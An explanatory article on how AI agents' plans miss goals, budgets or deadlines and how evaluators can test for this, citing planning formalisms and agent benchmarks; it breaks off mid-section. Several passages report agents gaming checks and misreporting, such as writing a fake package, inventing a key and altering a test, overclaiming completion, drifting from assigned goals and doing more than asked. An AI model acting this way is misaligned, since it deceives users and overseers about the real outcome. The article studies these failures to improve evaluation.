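# How AI agents' plans miss the goal, the budget or the deadline, and how to check for it

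## What it means for a plan to miss its goal or break its limits

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools, which are ordinary software such as a flight search, a calculator or a payment form. To use a tool, the model outputs a *tool call* with the tool's name and its inputs (say, San Francisco, Delhi and a date). The surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. A *plan* is the sequence of actions the agent commits to, or the document that describes them. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, with the agent's messages, tool calls and their results in order.

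A planning task has a goal and usually some constraints. Suppose a traveler asks an agent to plan a two-week trip for one person from San Francisco to India. The trip may cost at most $5,000 in total. The traveler needs the plan by 17:00 on Friday, because an airline is holding a fare until then.

If the agent plans two weeks in Vietnam, that is a *goal failure*, because carrying out the plan would not produce the result the traveler asked for. Two weeks in India for $7,000 is a *constraint failure*, because the plan achieves the result but breaks a condition on it. Practitioners sometimes call both goal failures, and the two are about equally bad for the traveler. An evaluator still needs to distinguish them because they require different checks. The Vietnam itinerary, for example, might cost $3,900 and pass every budget check while still missing the goal.

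If an agent finishes a grant proposal the day after the funder's deadline, nobody can submit it, however good it is. For many other jobs, running time hardly matters because a person can start the agent and come back later, which is probably why evaluators so often leave time out. An agent can also miss the goal while keeping within its limits. For example, an agent asked to assign 50 people to 30 hotel rooms might place 40 of them and report that the job is done. All 40 assignments may be correct, with no room over capacity, but the agent has missed the goal because 10 people have no room, and its report of completion is false.

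A simple evaluation of planning would miss some of these failures. The evaluator generates several plans for each task in a set, using a list of available tools, and counts how many plans are valid and how many attempts it takes to get a valid one. The evaluator also counts how many tool calls are valid, how many name a tool that does not exist, and how many pass the wrong parameters or the wrong values. None of these counts measures money or time. Evaluators may log average cost and duration separately, as measures of efficiency, but an average does not show whether a particular plan exceeded its limit.

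### Valid plans

Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, has an exact definition of a plan that works. In the version that Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use, a planning task has five parts:

- a set of states S, each a description of how things might stand
- a set of actions A
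- a transition function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s
- an initial state s₀
- a set of goal states G, which does not include s₀

The function γ is partial. If an action is impossible in a state, γ has no value for that state and action, and the action is *inapplicable* there. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It starts in state s₀, and each action produces the next state, s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t). The plan is executable if every action is applicable in the state where it occurs. It is valid if it is executable and the last state s_T belongs to G. Some tasks have no valid plan, and the correct answer to such a task is that it cannot be done.

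Nau (2025) gives a small example in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook. A robot is at loading dock d3, and a container is at dock d1, which adjoins both d2 and d3. The robot can move between adjoining docks, and it can take a container at its dock if it is carrying nothing. The plan is to move to d1, take the container, and move back to d3. Suppose the goal is for the robot to be at d3 with the container on board.

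Swapping the first two steps makes the plan no longer executable. The robot would have to take a container that is at another dock, so γ has no value and there is no next state. If the steps stay in their original order but the last one is changed to a move to d2, every action is applicable and the robot has the container, but it ends up at the wrong dock. Someone who checked this plan step by step would find no error. The Vietnam itinerary fails in the same way. Its flights exist and its hotels have rooms, but its last state is outside G.

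A programmer can easily leave out the second half of the test, the check that the plan reached its goal. Nau's basic procedure for running a plan returns success after the last action and tests for the goal only if the programmer adds a line to do so.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 40 solvable tasks, described in plain English but backed by a hidden formal model, and ran every plan through a validator. Depending on the prompting strategy, 46–64% of the plans contained an inapplicable action, while 2.5–9% were executable but missed the goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced this second kind of failure much more often when asked directly for a plan. Of its plans, 45% were executable but only 25% reached the goal, so a check of the individual actions would have passed nearly twice as many plans as worked.

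The researchers chose these older models because they lack training in long reasoning, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current systems do. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested later models on 360 newly generated tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 of them, against 234 for the best of three conventional planning programs. GPT-3.5 had solved none. The old claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds, at least for tasks that are fully specified in a formal language and where any valid plan will do. *TREK* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 agents on travel requests, which are messier, and the best agent produced a fully feasible itinerary for 46.2% of the solvable ones.

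Corrêa and colleagues left out tasks with numerical quantities or durations. This matters because the basic definition of a valid plan does not include a spending limit. In Nau's version, each action may have a cost, which can stand for money, time or something else, but the cost is used only to rank solutions. A solution is optimal if no other solution has a lower cost. Suppose the cheapest possible two weeks in India came to $5,600. That plan would be valid and even optimal, but the traveler could not use it because it would exceed the budget.

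The spending limit counts only if someone writes it in. One way is to include the remaining money in the state and allow a purchase only when its price is no more than the balance. A plan that overspends then contains an inapplicable action and fails, like the plan in which the robot reached for an absent container. Another way is to leave the task unchanged and separately test that the total cost of the actions is no more than $5,000. Time limits also have to be added, because classical planning doesn't represent time explicitly either.

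### Hard and soft constraints

Breaking some conditions makes a plan invalid, while breaking others only makes it worse. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) built this distinction into PDDL, the standard language for writing planning tasks. A *hard constraint* ("strong" in the paper) must hold in every valid plan. A *soft constraint* is one the user wants met but is prepared to give up, because meeting it would take too many resources or conflict with something else. Each soft constraint has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. Among the plans that satisfy all the hard constraints, the best is the one with the lowest total penalty.

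The same arithmetic applies to the trip. Suppose the traveler would like a nonstop flight (weight 10), trains rather than domestic flights (weight 5) and breakfast at the hotel (weight 1). A plan with a stopover and no breakfast has a penalty of 11. A plan with a domestic flight and no breakfast has a penalty of 6, so it is better. A third plan that met all three wishes would have a penalty of 0, but if it cost $5,300 it would still be rejected, because the $5,000 limit is hard and a low penalty can't make up for exceeding it.

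The original scheme records whether a plan breaks a soft constraint, but not by how much. If the traveler had said "around $5,000, ideally" and an evaluator recorded that as a soft constraint, a $5,010 trip and a $9,000 trip would get the same penalty. The evaluator can fix this by including the amount spent in the score, as Gerevini and Long do with fuel in one of their examples.

Evaluators differ on which constraints they treat as hard. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) follows the scoring rules of TravelPlanner, an earlier benchmark for travel-planning agents, where hard constraints include the user's budget, room type and a ban on flying. In *WorldTravel* (2026), a benchmark of 150 trips in five European cities, only timing constraints are hard: reserved entry slots, opening hours, minimum visit lengths and the transfers between places. Violating one makes the itinerary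 infeasible. Getting the cost right is a soft constraint, scored only for feasible itineraries.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the cost condition in *WorldTravel* covers picking the right tickets and adding up their prices, and sets no spending limit. But it still affects how to read a result, because an itinerary can count as feasible there even if its total cost is wrong, and "feasible" doesn't mean "affordable". In the text-only test, GPT-5.2 had the highest feasibility rate, and its feasible itineraries met about 85% of the soft constraints.

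### Two budgets and two kinds of time

The word "budget" covers two limits. The *plan budget* limits what the plan may cost to carry out, which is $5,000 for the trip to India. The *run budget* limits how much money, how many tool calls or how many tokens the agent may use while it works. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which providers measure and bill a model's use. The traveler might allow $10 for model fees and paid searches. An agent could use up the $10 comparing hotels and return no plan, with the $5,000 untouched. It could also spend 40 cents and return a plan for a trip that costs $5,600.

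*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the same distinction. Its "internal budget" is the computation the agent uses, mainly tokens, and its "external budget" is what the agent's actions commit in the world. In the paper's warehouse simulation, the external budget has separate caps on dollars, weeks and storage space, so staying under the dollar cap does not make up for exceeding the space cap.

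They also say the limits take effect differently. When a run exceeds its token cap, they cut it off and count it as a failure, which is hard to overlook. A plan's budget has no such cutoff unless somebody builds one. The agent can keep adding hotels past $5,000 and finish the document, which will have the same layout as an affordable plan.

Time limits divide in a similar way. The *plan schedule* is the set of times and durations inside the plan, such as opening hours and connections. If the flight lands in Delhi at 18:00 and the plan has the traveler boarding a train across the city at 18:40, the schedule is broken, no matter when the agent delivered the plan. The *delivery deadline* is the time by which the agent must deliver its output for it to be usable, here 17:00 on Friday. A plan that arrives at 17:20 misses this deadline even if all its connections work.

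Planning research long dealt only with the schedule. PDDL3, for instance, has a "within" operator for deadlines, but it measures time along the plan's own timeline and doesn't account for when the planner produces the plan. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) explains that standard temporal planning counts the time that passes while the plan runs but ignores the time spent planning. *Situated* temporal planning starts the clock when planning starts. If the planner produces the complete plan at time t_n, and each action a starts at time t_a, then t_n ≤ t_a must hold for every action.

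For the traveler the first action is to buy the held fare, which is possible only until 17:00 on Friday, and so the delivery deadline follows from the plan's own first step. At 17:20 that step has become inapplicable, and the plan is no longer valid even though not a word of it has changed. (How much a late plan is still worth depends on what else the traveler could do with it.)

Coles and colleagues also study planners that may act before the plan is complete, such as a robot that puts the water on to boil while it is still planning the rest of dinner. The traveler's agent could likewise buy the fare at 16:55, before choosing the hotels. That would secure the fare, but the agent may be unable to undo the purchase, and the traveler would then lose the money if the remaining two weeks turned out to cost too much.

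### Why such plans are hard to spot

Most of these problems may not be visible in the plan itself. The total may leave out a cost, and an itinerary wouldn't normally mention the Friday deadline. The agent's own account is also weak evidence. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes what an agent outputs at the end of a run from the *outcome*, which is the state of the world afterward. For example, a booking agent may output "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

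People who read a plan do not reliably catch its faults. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. They varied how much people could take part in planning and execution. Taking part helped people repair poor plans and fix errors during execution, though in some tasks it made the plans worse. It did not make people's trust better match whether the results were right. He and colleagues suspect that the plans were plausible enough to mislead people.

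Why can a plan look finished and correct when it goes to the wrong country, costs too much or arrives too late? What would a person have to check to notice the problem?

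## Writing the request down as conditions that can be tested

The traveler's request is too loose to check a plan against. It leaves open whether the $5,000 has to cover meals, whether "two weeks" includes the flights, and whose clock decides when it is 17:00. The evaluator therefore starts by rewriting the request as a table of conditions, preferably before reading any plan, because an attractive itinerary makes it easy to interpret a vague request generously.

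A condition is testable if two people with the same plan and the same data would reach the same verdict. "A comfortable hotel" is not testable, but "a private room with air conditioning" is. For the trip to India, the table might look like this:

| Condition | Exact test | Data needed | Hard or soft | When to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Apart from travel days, the traveler spends every night in India | Itinerary, hotel addresses | Hard | On the draft |
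| Length | The traveler is away from San Francisco for 13 to 15 nights | Flight dates | Hard | On the draft |
| Completeness | Every night has a room, a sleeper train or a flight | Itinerary | Hard | On the draft |
| Total cost | All costs, as defined below, add up to at most $5,000 | Prices, taxes, fees, exchange rate | Hard | On the draft and just before paying |
| Entry | The traveler has a valid visa, can get one before departure, or needs none | Passport, visa rules, processing times | Hard | Before buying the fare |
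| Availability | Every flight, train and room has a free place on its date | Live booking data | Hard | On the draft and just before paying |
| Connections | The gap between each arrival and the next departure is long enough for the transfer | Timetables, transfer times | Hard | On the draft |
| Opening hours | Each visit falls within the opening hours for that date | Opening hours | Soft, weight 3 per failed visit | On the draft |
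| Nonstop flight | The flights to and from India have no stopover | Flight details | Soft, weight 10 | On the draft |
| Trains | The plan contains no domestic flight | Itinerary | Soft, weight 5 | On the draft |
| Breakfast | Every room rate includes breakfast | Hotel rates | Soft, weight 1 | On the draft |
| Delivery | The traveler has the complete plan by 17:00 on Friday, San Francisco time | Time of receipt | Hard | On delivery |

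Several rows required a decision. The length is a range because the flight out lands at least a calendar day after it leaves, so "two weeks" could mean 14 nights away from home or 14 nights in India. *WorldTravel* treats opening hours as hard, but they are soft here because a closed museum would spoil only an afternoon. A museum's hours would be hard if it were the reason for the trip. Availability needs two tests because a seat that is free on Wednesday may be gone by Friday.

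### What the $5,000 has to cover

Suppose a plan lists $1,500 for flights, $1,950 for 13 nights in hotels, $700 for transport within India and $500 for tickets and guides, for a total of $4,650. Food at $25 a day for 14 days brings the total to exactly $5,000, which meets a limit of "at most $5,000" but not one of "under $5,000". An $80 visa and $195 in hotel taxes bring it to $5,275. Whether the plan passes therefore depends on which expenses the evaluator counts and whether the limit allows exactly $5,000.

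The test also has to fix a date for the exchange rate, because hotels that charge 175,500 rupees cost $1,950 when a dollar buys 90 rupees and about $2,041 when it buys 86. For one traveler, "per person" and "in total" mean nearly the same thing, though a tour operator's price per person often assumes that two people share a room. If a friend came along, the limit for the two of them could be either $5,000 or $10,000.

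Benchmarks also differ in how they count costs toward a budget. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example budget summary for three people spending two days in Nanjing. It multiplies train tickets and meals by three and the room rate by two rooms, but counts local rides once because one car holds all three people. The total is 2,923 yuan, including 1,338 for meals. The TREK benchmark, by Qi and colleagues, counts flights, rooms, attraction tickets and rental cars, but not food. Without meals, the Nanjing trip would cost 1,585 yuan, so an itinerary that is within budget on TREK could be far over it on DEEPPLANNING.

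For the trip to India, the total could cover everything the traveler has to pay for between leaving home and returning, including taxes, compulsory fees and the visa, plus $25 a day for food. The evaluator would convert the total to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the test.

### Stated, environmental and unstated constraints

The traveler stated only some of the conditions in the table, such as the destination, the spending limit and the deadline. Availability, connections and opening hours come from the environment. The entry condition depends on which passport the traveler holds, and they did not mention that.

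Zhang and colleagues build environmental constraints into their tasks. They start with a basic trip, add the user's requirements, and then add obstacles that an agent can discover only by using its tools, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day. They also examined 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and counted 86 violations of implicit constraints (one run can contain several). In one, an agent tries to book a flight for four people when only two tickets remain. The count also includes plans that conflict with common sense.

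Nobody can list such obstacles in advance, so the evaluator has to write a general rule, choose a data source, and look up every booking in it. The agent's trajectory is a poor source because it won't show a conflict if the agent never looked up the museum's hours.

Qi and colleagues score needs that the traveler never mentioned, which is more contentious. Most requests in TREK describe the traveler with one to three of 13 labels, such as "with children" or "disabled traveler", and each label has a fixed list of facilities. For each label, city and type of booking, the scoring code checks whether the best booking has at least one facility from the list. The score is the average of these checks, with an extra quality test for luxury travelers and food lovers.

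There is a good case for scoring needs that the request only implies. People who use wheelchairs may not think to ask for a step-free entrance, but a hotel without one is useless to them, however cheap it is. An evaluator who scored only the stated conditions would not mark a plan down for booking that hotel. Scoring implied needs was also fair to the agents, because Qi and colleagues told them that the description of the traveler was a requirement and would affect their score.

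Somebody has to decide what each kind of traveler needs, and some of those assumptions can be stereotypes. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys behind the labels show that these groups of travelers exist, but don't establish which facilities each group needs. An earlier version of TREK ruled out nineteen pairs of labels as incompatible, including "disabled traveler" with "nightlife enthusiast". The researchers dropped nearly all of these bans after an audit found thousands of places that suited both labels in every pair. Age is also a weak guide, since most Americans aged 65 and over don't have a mobility disability (26.9% do, according to a figure the researchers cite).

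The scoring rule can also be too lenient. A hotel needs only one facility from the list to pass. The list for disabled travelers includes Braille signs, so a hotel with Braille signs and steps at the door would pass for someone in a wheelchair. The request also contains the label itself, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent could infer the need from a remark such as "my grandmother struggles with stairs".

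An unstated need should probably be a hard condition only if it follows from a fact the evaluator knows and almost nobody in the user's position could do without it. The visa and a step-free room for a wheelchair user both qualify. Less certain needs can be soft conditions with a separate score, so that disagreement about them doesn't change the verdict on the rest of the plan.

### Constraints that surface during the work

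Some conditions come up only after the agent has started. The traveler might not think to mention that they never take overnight trains until they see a draft.

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *AdaPlanBench* with 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. To create constraints, they had several models propose solutions, then wrote constraints that ruled out the tools in those solutions. For an iron, the *world constraint* could be that there is no iron at home, and the *user constraint* that the user is worried about tools that generate high heat. They repeated the process with the existing constraints in place, which blocked more and more of the obvious solutions. In the medium version, a task has about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints on average.

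The agent sees only the task at first and proposes a plan, which language models check against the hidden constraints. A simulated user tells the agent which constraints it broke, while the others stay hidden, and the agent revises the plan. The run ends when a plan breaks no constraint or the agent runs out of turns. It also ends if the agent goes two turns in a row without breaking a new constraint, since it is then probably repeating violations it already knows about. To count as a success, the final plan must also average at least 4 out of 5 for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

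GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, scored highest of the ten models, at 67.75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 91% of its runs with a plan that broke no constraint, but only 35% of its runs succeeded. Its lowest average rating was for effectiveness, which measures whether the plan would accomplish the task. Many of its plans apparently avoided every forbidden tool but fell short of the goal as a result.

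Forgetting constraints explains only part of why models fail to satisfy them. When Liu and colleagues gave four models a list of all the disclosed constraints at every turn, the share of runs ending in a plan that met the constraints typically rose by 5–15%, but accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four. Tasks with only user constraints were harder than tasks with only world constraints, possibly because a user constraint such as "no high heat" rules out many tools, while a world constraint such as "no iron" rules out one.

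The agents also received feedback on the ratings their plans had failed. Accuracy improved by around 10%, but the share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell by roughly 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones. The agents often fixed the latest fault but broke a condition the plan had met before. An evaluator should therefore retest every row of the table after each revision.

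Recording when the agent learned of each condition also helps. Proposing an overnight train before the traveler objects is not a mistake, but proposing it again afterward is. *AdaPlanBench* makes this distinction by counting repeated violations separately. However, its constraints all concern tools and their properties, so its results are little evidence of how agents handle limits on a plan's running total, such as a budget.

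### Requests that no plan can meet

If the cheapest two weeks in India that meet the other hard conditions cost $5,600, the correct answer is that $5,000 isn't enough. An evaluation that contains only solvable tasks can't show whether an agent would notice that a task can't be done.

A third of the tasks in TREK, 267 of 800, are infeasible. Qi and colleagues made 89 of them for each of three causes:

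- **Entity:** the request insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that is not in the database.
- **Route:** the request needs a direct flight between two cities, and the database has none.
- **Budget:** the limit is 55–92% of the lowest achievable cost.

The traveler's $5,000 would be 89% of $5,600, so the trip would count as one of the budget tasks. In the solvable tasks with tight budgets, the limit is only 2–10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan, so agents have to tell whether a budget is slightly too small or just large enough.

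A refusal counts only if the agent correctly states why the request can't be met, which the scoring code works out from the database. A refusal that gives the wrong cause scores zero, the same as an invented itinerary. This is strict but reasonable, because a traveler who is wrongly told that there is no flight will change the destination when they only needed another $600.

GPT-5.6 gave the correct refusal on 97.0% of the infeasible tasks, while the weakest agent, Qwen3-Next-80B, did so on 23.2%. GPT-5.6 misjudged feasibility on 4.4% of all 800 tasks, which works out to 8 infeasible tasks and about 27 solvable ones, so it did not get its score by refusing everything.

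Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues got a very different result in October 2026. Their systems recognized an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. They wrongly refused once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks.

Much of the gap probably comes from how much work it takes to discover the problem. In TREK, a search for a nonexistent hotel or flight returns nothing, and only the budget tasks require more work. In the October study, an agent had to work out from the rules that no sequence of actions could succeed, for example when the destination city had no truck. Qi and colleagues also listed the three possible causes in the instructions and told agents to look up a place by name before claiming that it did not exist. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues told their systems how to declare a task unsolvable, but did not list the possible causes.

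Another difference is that the October study used only older models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash families. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because Amazon's Nova Pro is about as old. It produced no fully correct itinerary in the tests by Qi and colleagues, yet it named the right cause on 59.9% of the infeasible tasks.

A third measurement falls between these two. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three models on solvable tasks. To make the tasks infeasible, they then removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human annotators checked 283 of the resulting 1,036 tasks and confirmed 268 as infeasible. The nine models tested were instructed to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead on 23.5% of the tasks, and the worst model on 73.9%. Going ahead and failing used two to five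 times as many tokens as stopping early.

Cheng and colleagues also had one model plan the work and another carry it out. The best pair wrongly continued on only 2.6% of the tasks, perhaps because the planner had to identify the necessary tools first. However, agents sometimes produced the correct answer without the missing tool. In 91 of 100 such cases the researchers checked, the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools. The researchers suspect that the models had memorized the answers, but some of the tasks may have been feasible all along.

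### When to ask, refuse or offer the nearest plan

Qi and colleagues forbid agents to ask the user anything, which simplifies scoring but removes an option that a real agent would have. *Value of information* is the usual way to decide whether a question is worthwhile, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes it as a starting point. Let θ be what the traveler means, and L(a, θ) the loss if the agent acts on interpretation a. The value of a complete answer is

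min_a E[L(a, θ)] − E[min_a L(a, θ)]

The value of asking a question is the expected loss if the agent acts on its best guess, minus the expected loss if it knows the answer. The agent should ask if this value is greater than the loss caused by asking.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the $5,000 includes food. If it leaves food out of the budget and is wrong, the traveler can't afford the trip, a loss of 100 on an arbitrary scale. If it includes food and is wrong, the trip is a little more modest than necessary, a loss of 10. Including food therefore has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 0.7 × 100 = 70 for leaving it out. Asking would avoid that loss of 3, but if asking is itself a loss of 5, the agent should include food and state that assumption in the plan. If the agent can't tell whether the traveler wants mountains or beaches, and a wrong guess is a loss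 of 60, guessing at even odds has an expected loss of 30, so it should ask.

An agent will rarely have such numbers. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler test of whether the user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how much asking questions helps agents by deleting information from tasks they could otherwise do. It classed the missing information as *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed without it, *divergent* if the outcomes varied, and *benign* if agents reliably filled the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of 100 altered tool-use tasks, and on 78% when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its runs but improved less than half as much per question as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini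 3 Flash asked questions in only half of its runs.

Questions burden some users more than others. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. Its gain from asking was 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. They also found that vague wording could do more harm than a missing detail, because it led agents to make confident but incorrect assumptions. A budget of "$5,000" carries a similar risk because it looks complete.

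Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked for clarification on every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate model assigns to the correct answer.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies responses to an incomplete request in a way that is useful for scoring, by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. An evaluator could require a question when the gap is critical to the outcome and the user is available, and accept a stated assumption when the gap is minor. The evaluator would also deduct a small penalty for each question to account for the user's time. A silent guess should be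 recorded even if it turns out to be right, because guessing without saying so could ruin the next plan.

Refusal is appropriate when the hard conditions conflict. Outside a closed database like TREK's, an agent that has found no affordable plan has not proved that none exists. It can make a stronger case by adding up the cheapest fare, the cheapest lodging for 13 nights, the visa and the food. If that sum exceeds $5,000, no combination of the options it has searched can fit the budget. The evaluator should give credit for a refusal only if the task is infeasible and the agent names the conflict. It should count a refusal of a solvable task as a failure.

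A refusal alone doesn't help a traveler whose fare expires on Friday, so the agent can also offer the nearest feasible plan, which relaxes one condition as little as possible and meets all the others. That might be two weeks for $5,600 or ten days for $4,900. The traveler has to choose between them, so the agent should say which condition each one relaxes and buy nothing until the traveler decides.

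Qi and colleagues give no credit for such an offer, because a refusal in TREK comes with an empty plan. An evaluator could score the refusal first and then test the alternative against the table. The alternative would have to meet every hard condition except the relaxed one, and the penalty would grow with how far it missed that one. If the agent presents the $5,600 trip as meeting the original request, that is an ordinary constraint failure and should get no credit for coming close.

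## Checking that the agent pursued the right goal

In the table for the trip to India, the rows for destination, length and completeness describe the goal. An evaluator should check these before the budget, because there is little point in pricing a trip to the wrong country. The check is quick if the agent has produced a short itinerary, but takes more work if it has run for hours and made bookings, because the bookings, the trajectory and the agent's closing message may not match.

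### How an agent ends up serving the wrong goal

Sometimes the agent misreads the request. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents, and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of those episodes, the agent had acted on a misreading of the request. For example, an agent took "pagination" to mean a list that keeps loading as the reader scrolls, when the programmer wanted separate pages.

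In 44% of these misreadings, the programmer had left out something important. In many of the others, the request was probably clear and the agent got it wrong, but the study doesn't count those cases separately. It also can't include misreadings that the programmer either never noticed or fixed without comment.

If a request is ambiguous, the agent may guess. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks and on versions of each with ambiguous or missing information. In one, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary. The tests used five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to its tools. On average, agents completed 77.0% of the fully specified tasks, 25.9% of those with an ambiguous goal and 13.8% of those with a missing goal.

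Some runs failed only because the agent asked a question and nobody answered. But Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have raised the result for ambiguous goals only to 32.5%. In three of the harnesses, agents asked questions in only 8.5–10.7% of the runs with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. However, even a sensible guess counts only if it produces the outcome originally intended.

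An agent can also replace the goal with an easier one. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, asked agents to set up software that needed a package they had no legitimate way to get. SetupX, an agent running Qwen3.5 Plus, should have reported the problem, but in all 16 runs it wrote a fake package so that the software's tests would pass. It still did this in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt explicitly forbade it. When another test needed a secret key, SetupX invented one and changed the test to accept it.

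The substitution can be avoided. Matter built a simpler agent with both the rule and a clear way to stop and report a problem. This agent faked nothing in 16 runs with two models.

Other coding agents take similar shortcuts. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, they tend to look for a finished solution in the project's history instead of working one out. In *SpecBench* (2026), one program passed 97% of the tests available during development and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits were rare in that benchmark, and more often the parts of a program worked separately but failed together. For example, a database program could handle each type of command but not a query that combined several.

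In a similar failure, the agent finishes part of the job and treats it as the whole. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review every file in a collection. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The traveler's agent would make the same mistake if it booked the flights and nine nights of hotels and then stopped.

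An agent's goal may shift over a long run. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, called this *goal drift* and found it in every agent they tested. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio and had to maximize profit, while under pressure from messages and news to favor companies with low emissions. If the whole budget is invested, the drift score is the share in stocks that don't fit the assigned goal, so an agent with a fifth of its money in those stocks scores 0.2.

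Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini showed zero or near-zero drift from its goal. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments.

In another version, the agent had to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models recognized that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old environmental stocks. An evaluator who looked only at their latest decisions would have seen no drift. So if one agent takes over a half-finished trip from another, the evaluator should also check the bookings the new agent inherited.

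Agents can also do more than they were asked, as they did in 10.2% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied. For instance, an agent might edit code when the programmer had only asked a question about it. The researchers did not test whether this becomes more likely as a run gets longer, and nobody seems to have measured that well yet. The share was lower in command-line sessions, which tended to be longer, but those sessions also involved different agents and work.

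### The final state, the trajectory and the report

The *final state* is the outcome of the run, such as the bookings on record with the airline and hotels. If the agent has only written a plan, it is what would result from carrying out the plan. Comparing the final state with the table is the most direct test of the goal, and it immediately shows that the Vietnam itinerary misses the goal.

However, this comparison misses anything that doesn't change the state. If the agent books the right flight but tells the traveler that it leaves at 17:00 when it leaves at 23:00, the comparison will find no error. The comparison also fails if the evaluator tests a substitute for the goal. Matter's agents were supposed to produce working software, but the harnesses scored them mainly on whether tests could run or pass, so they recorded most of the runs with fake packages as successes.

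The trajectory would have shown the agent writing the fake package. It can also show that the agent never opened a file or paid without permission. It is weaker evidence of what happened outside the run, since a tool can return a confirmation for a booking that later fails. Even when each step is sensible, the steps together can lead to the wrong result.

A reader can go through a trajectory and still miss a failure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gave five language models transcripts of customer-service runs and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The score measured how well each model separated real successes from failures that the agent had presented as successes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65. Confident closing messages were part of the problem, but removing them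 raised the best model's score only from 0.58 to 0.64.

The agent's own report is the easiest thing to check. It shows an evaluator what the agent told the user and, if the agent disclosed it, how the agent interpreted an ambiguous request. It leaves out any failure that the agent did not notice or chose not to mention.

Comparing these sources is often more useful than reading any of them alone. Comparing the report with the final state would show that the airline doesn't have a reservation the agent reported, and comparing it with the trajectory would show that the agent never opened a file it claimed to have read. But the report, trajectory and final state can all match even if the agent misread the request. If the traveler asked for two weeks in Kerala and the agent booked, recorded and reported two weeks in Rajasthan, the evaluator would find the mistake only by going back to the request.

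### Sorting failures with a hidden formal model

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls with a two-handed robot, delivering packages, assigning internet traffic to servers and finding beds for hospital patients. A validator checked every run against the task's hidden formal model, so neither a person nor a language model had to judge the results. The success rates below are for the 40 solvable tasks.

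In 1,200 of the study's 1,800 runs, the system worked *offline*, meaning it read the description and returned a complete plan. In the other 600, it worked *online*, carrying out one action at a time through tools. An online agent could check the current state at any time, but attempting an impossible action ended the run immediately. The researchers chose this rule because such an action could be dangerous or illegal in a real system.

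The study tested GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, GPT-4o from August 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, which came out a few months later. All four were around two years old when the study appeared in October 2026. GPT-4o did best in both settings. It solved 31 of the 40 tasks offline (77.5%) when prompted to reason before giving its plan, but only 16 online (40%).

An online agent should do at least as well as an offline one, because it could fetch the full description with four tool calls, work out a complete plan and then carry it out. Every successful offline plan was short enough to fit within the limit on calls. The environment therefore did not cause the online agents' worse results. The agents rarely checked their beliefs about the state before acting on them. They looked at the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never looked in 58% of the runs in which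 they acted.

Each failed run on a solvable task received one label:

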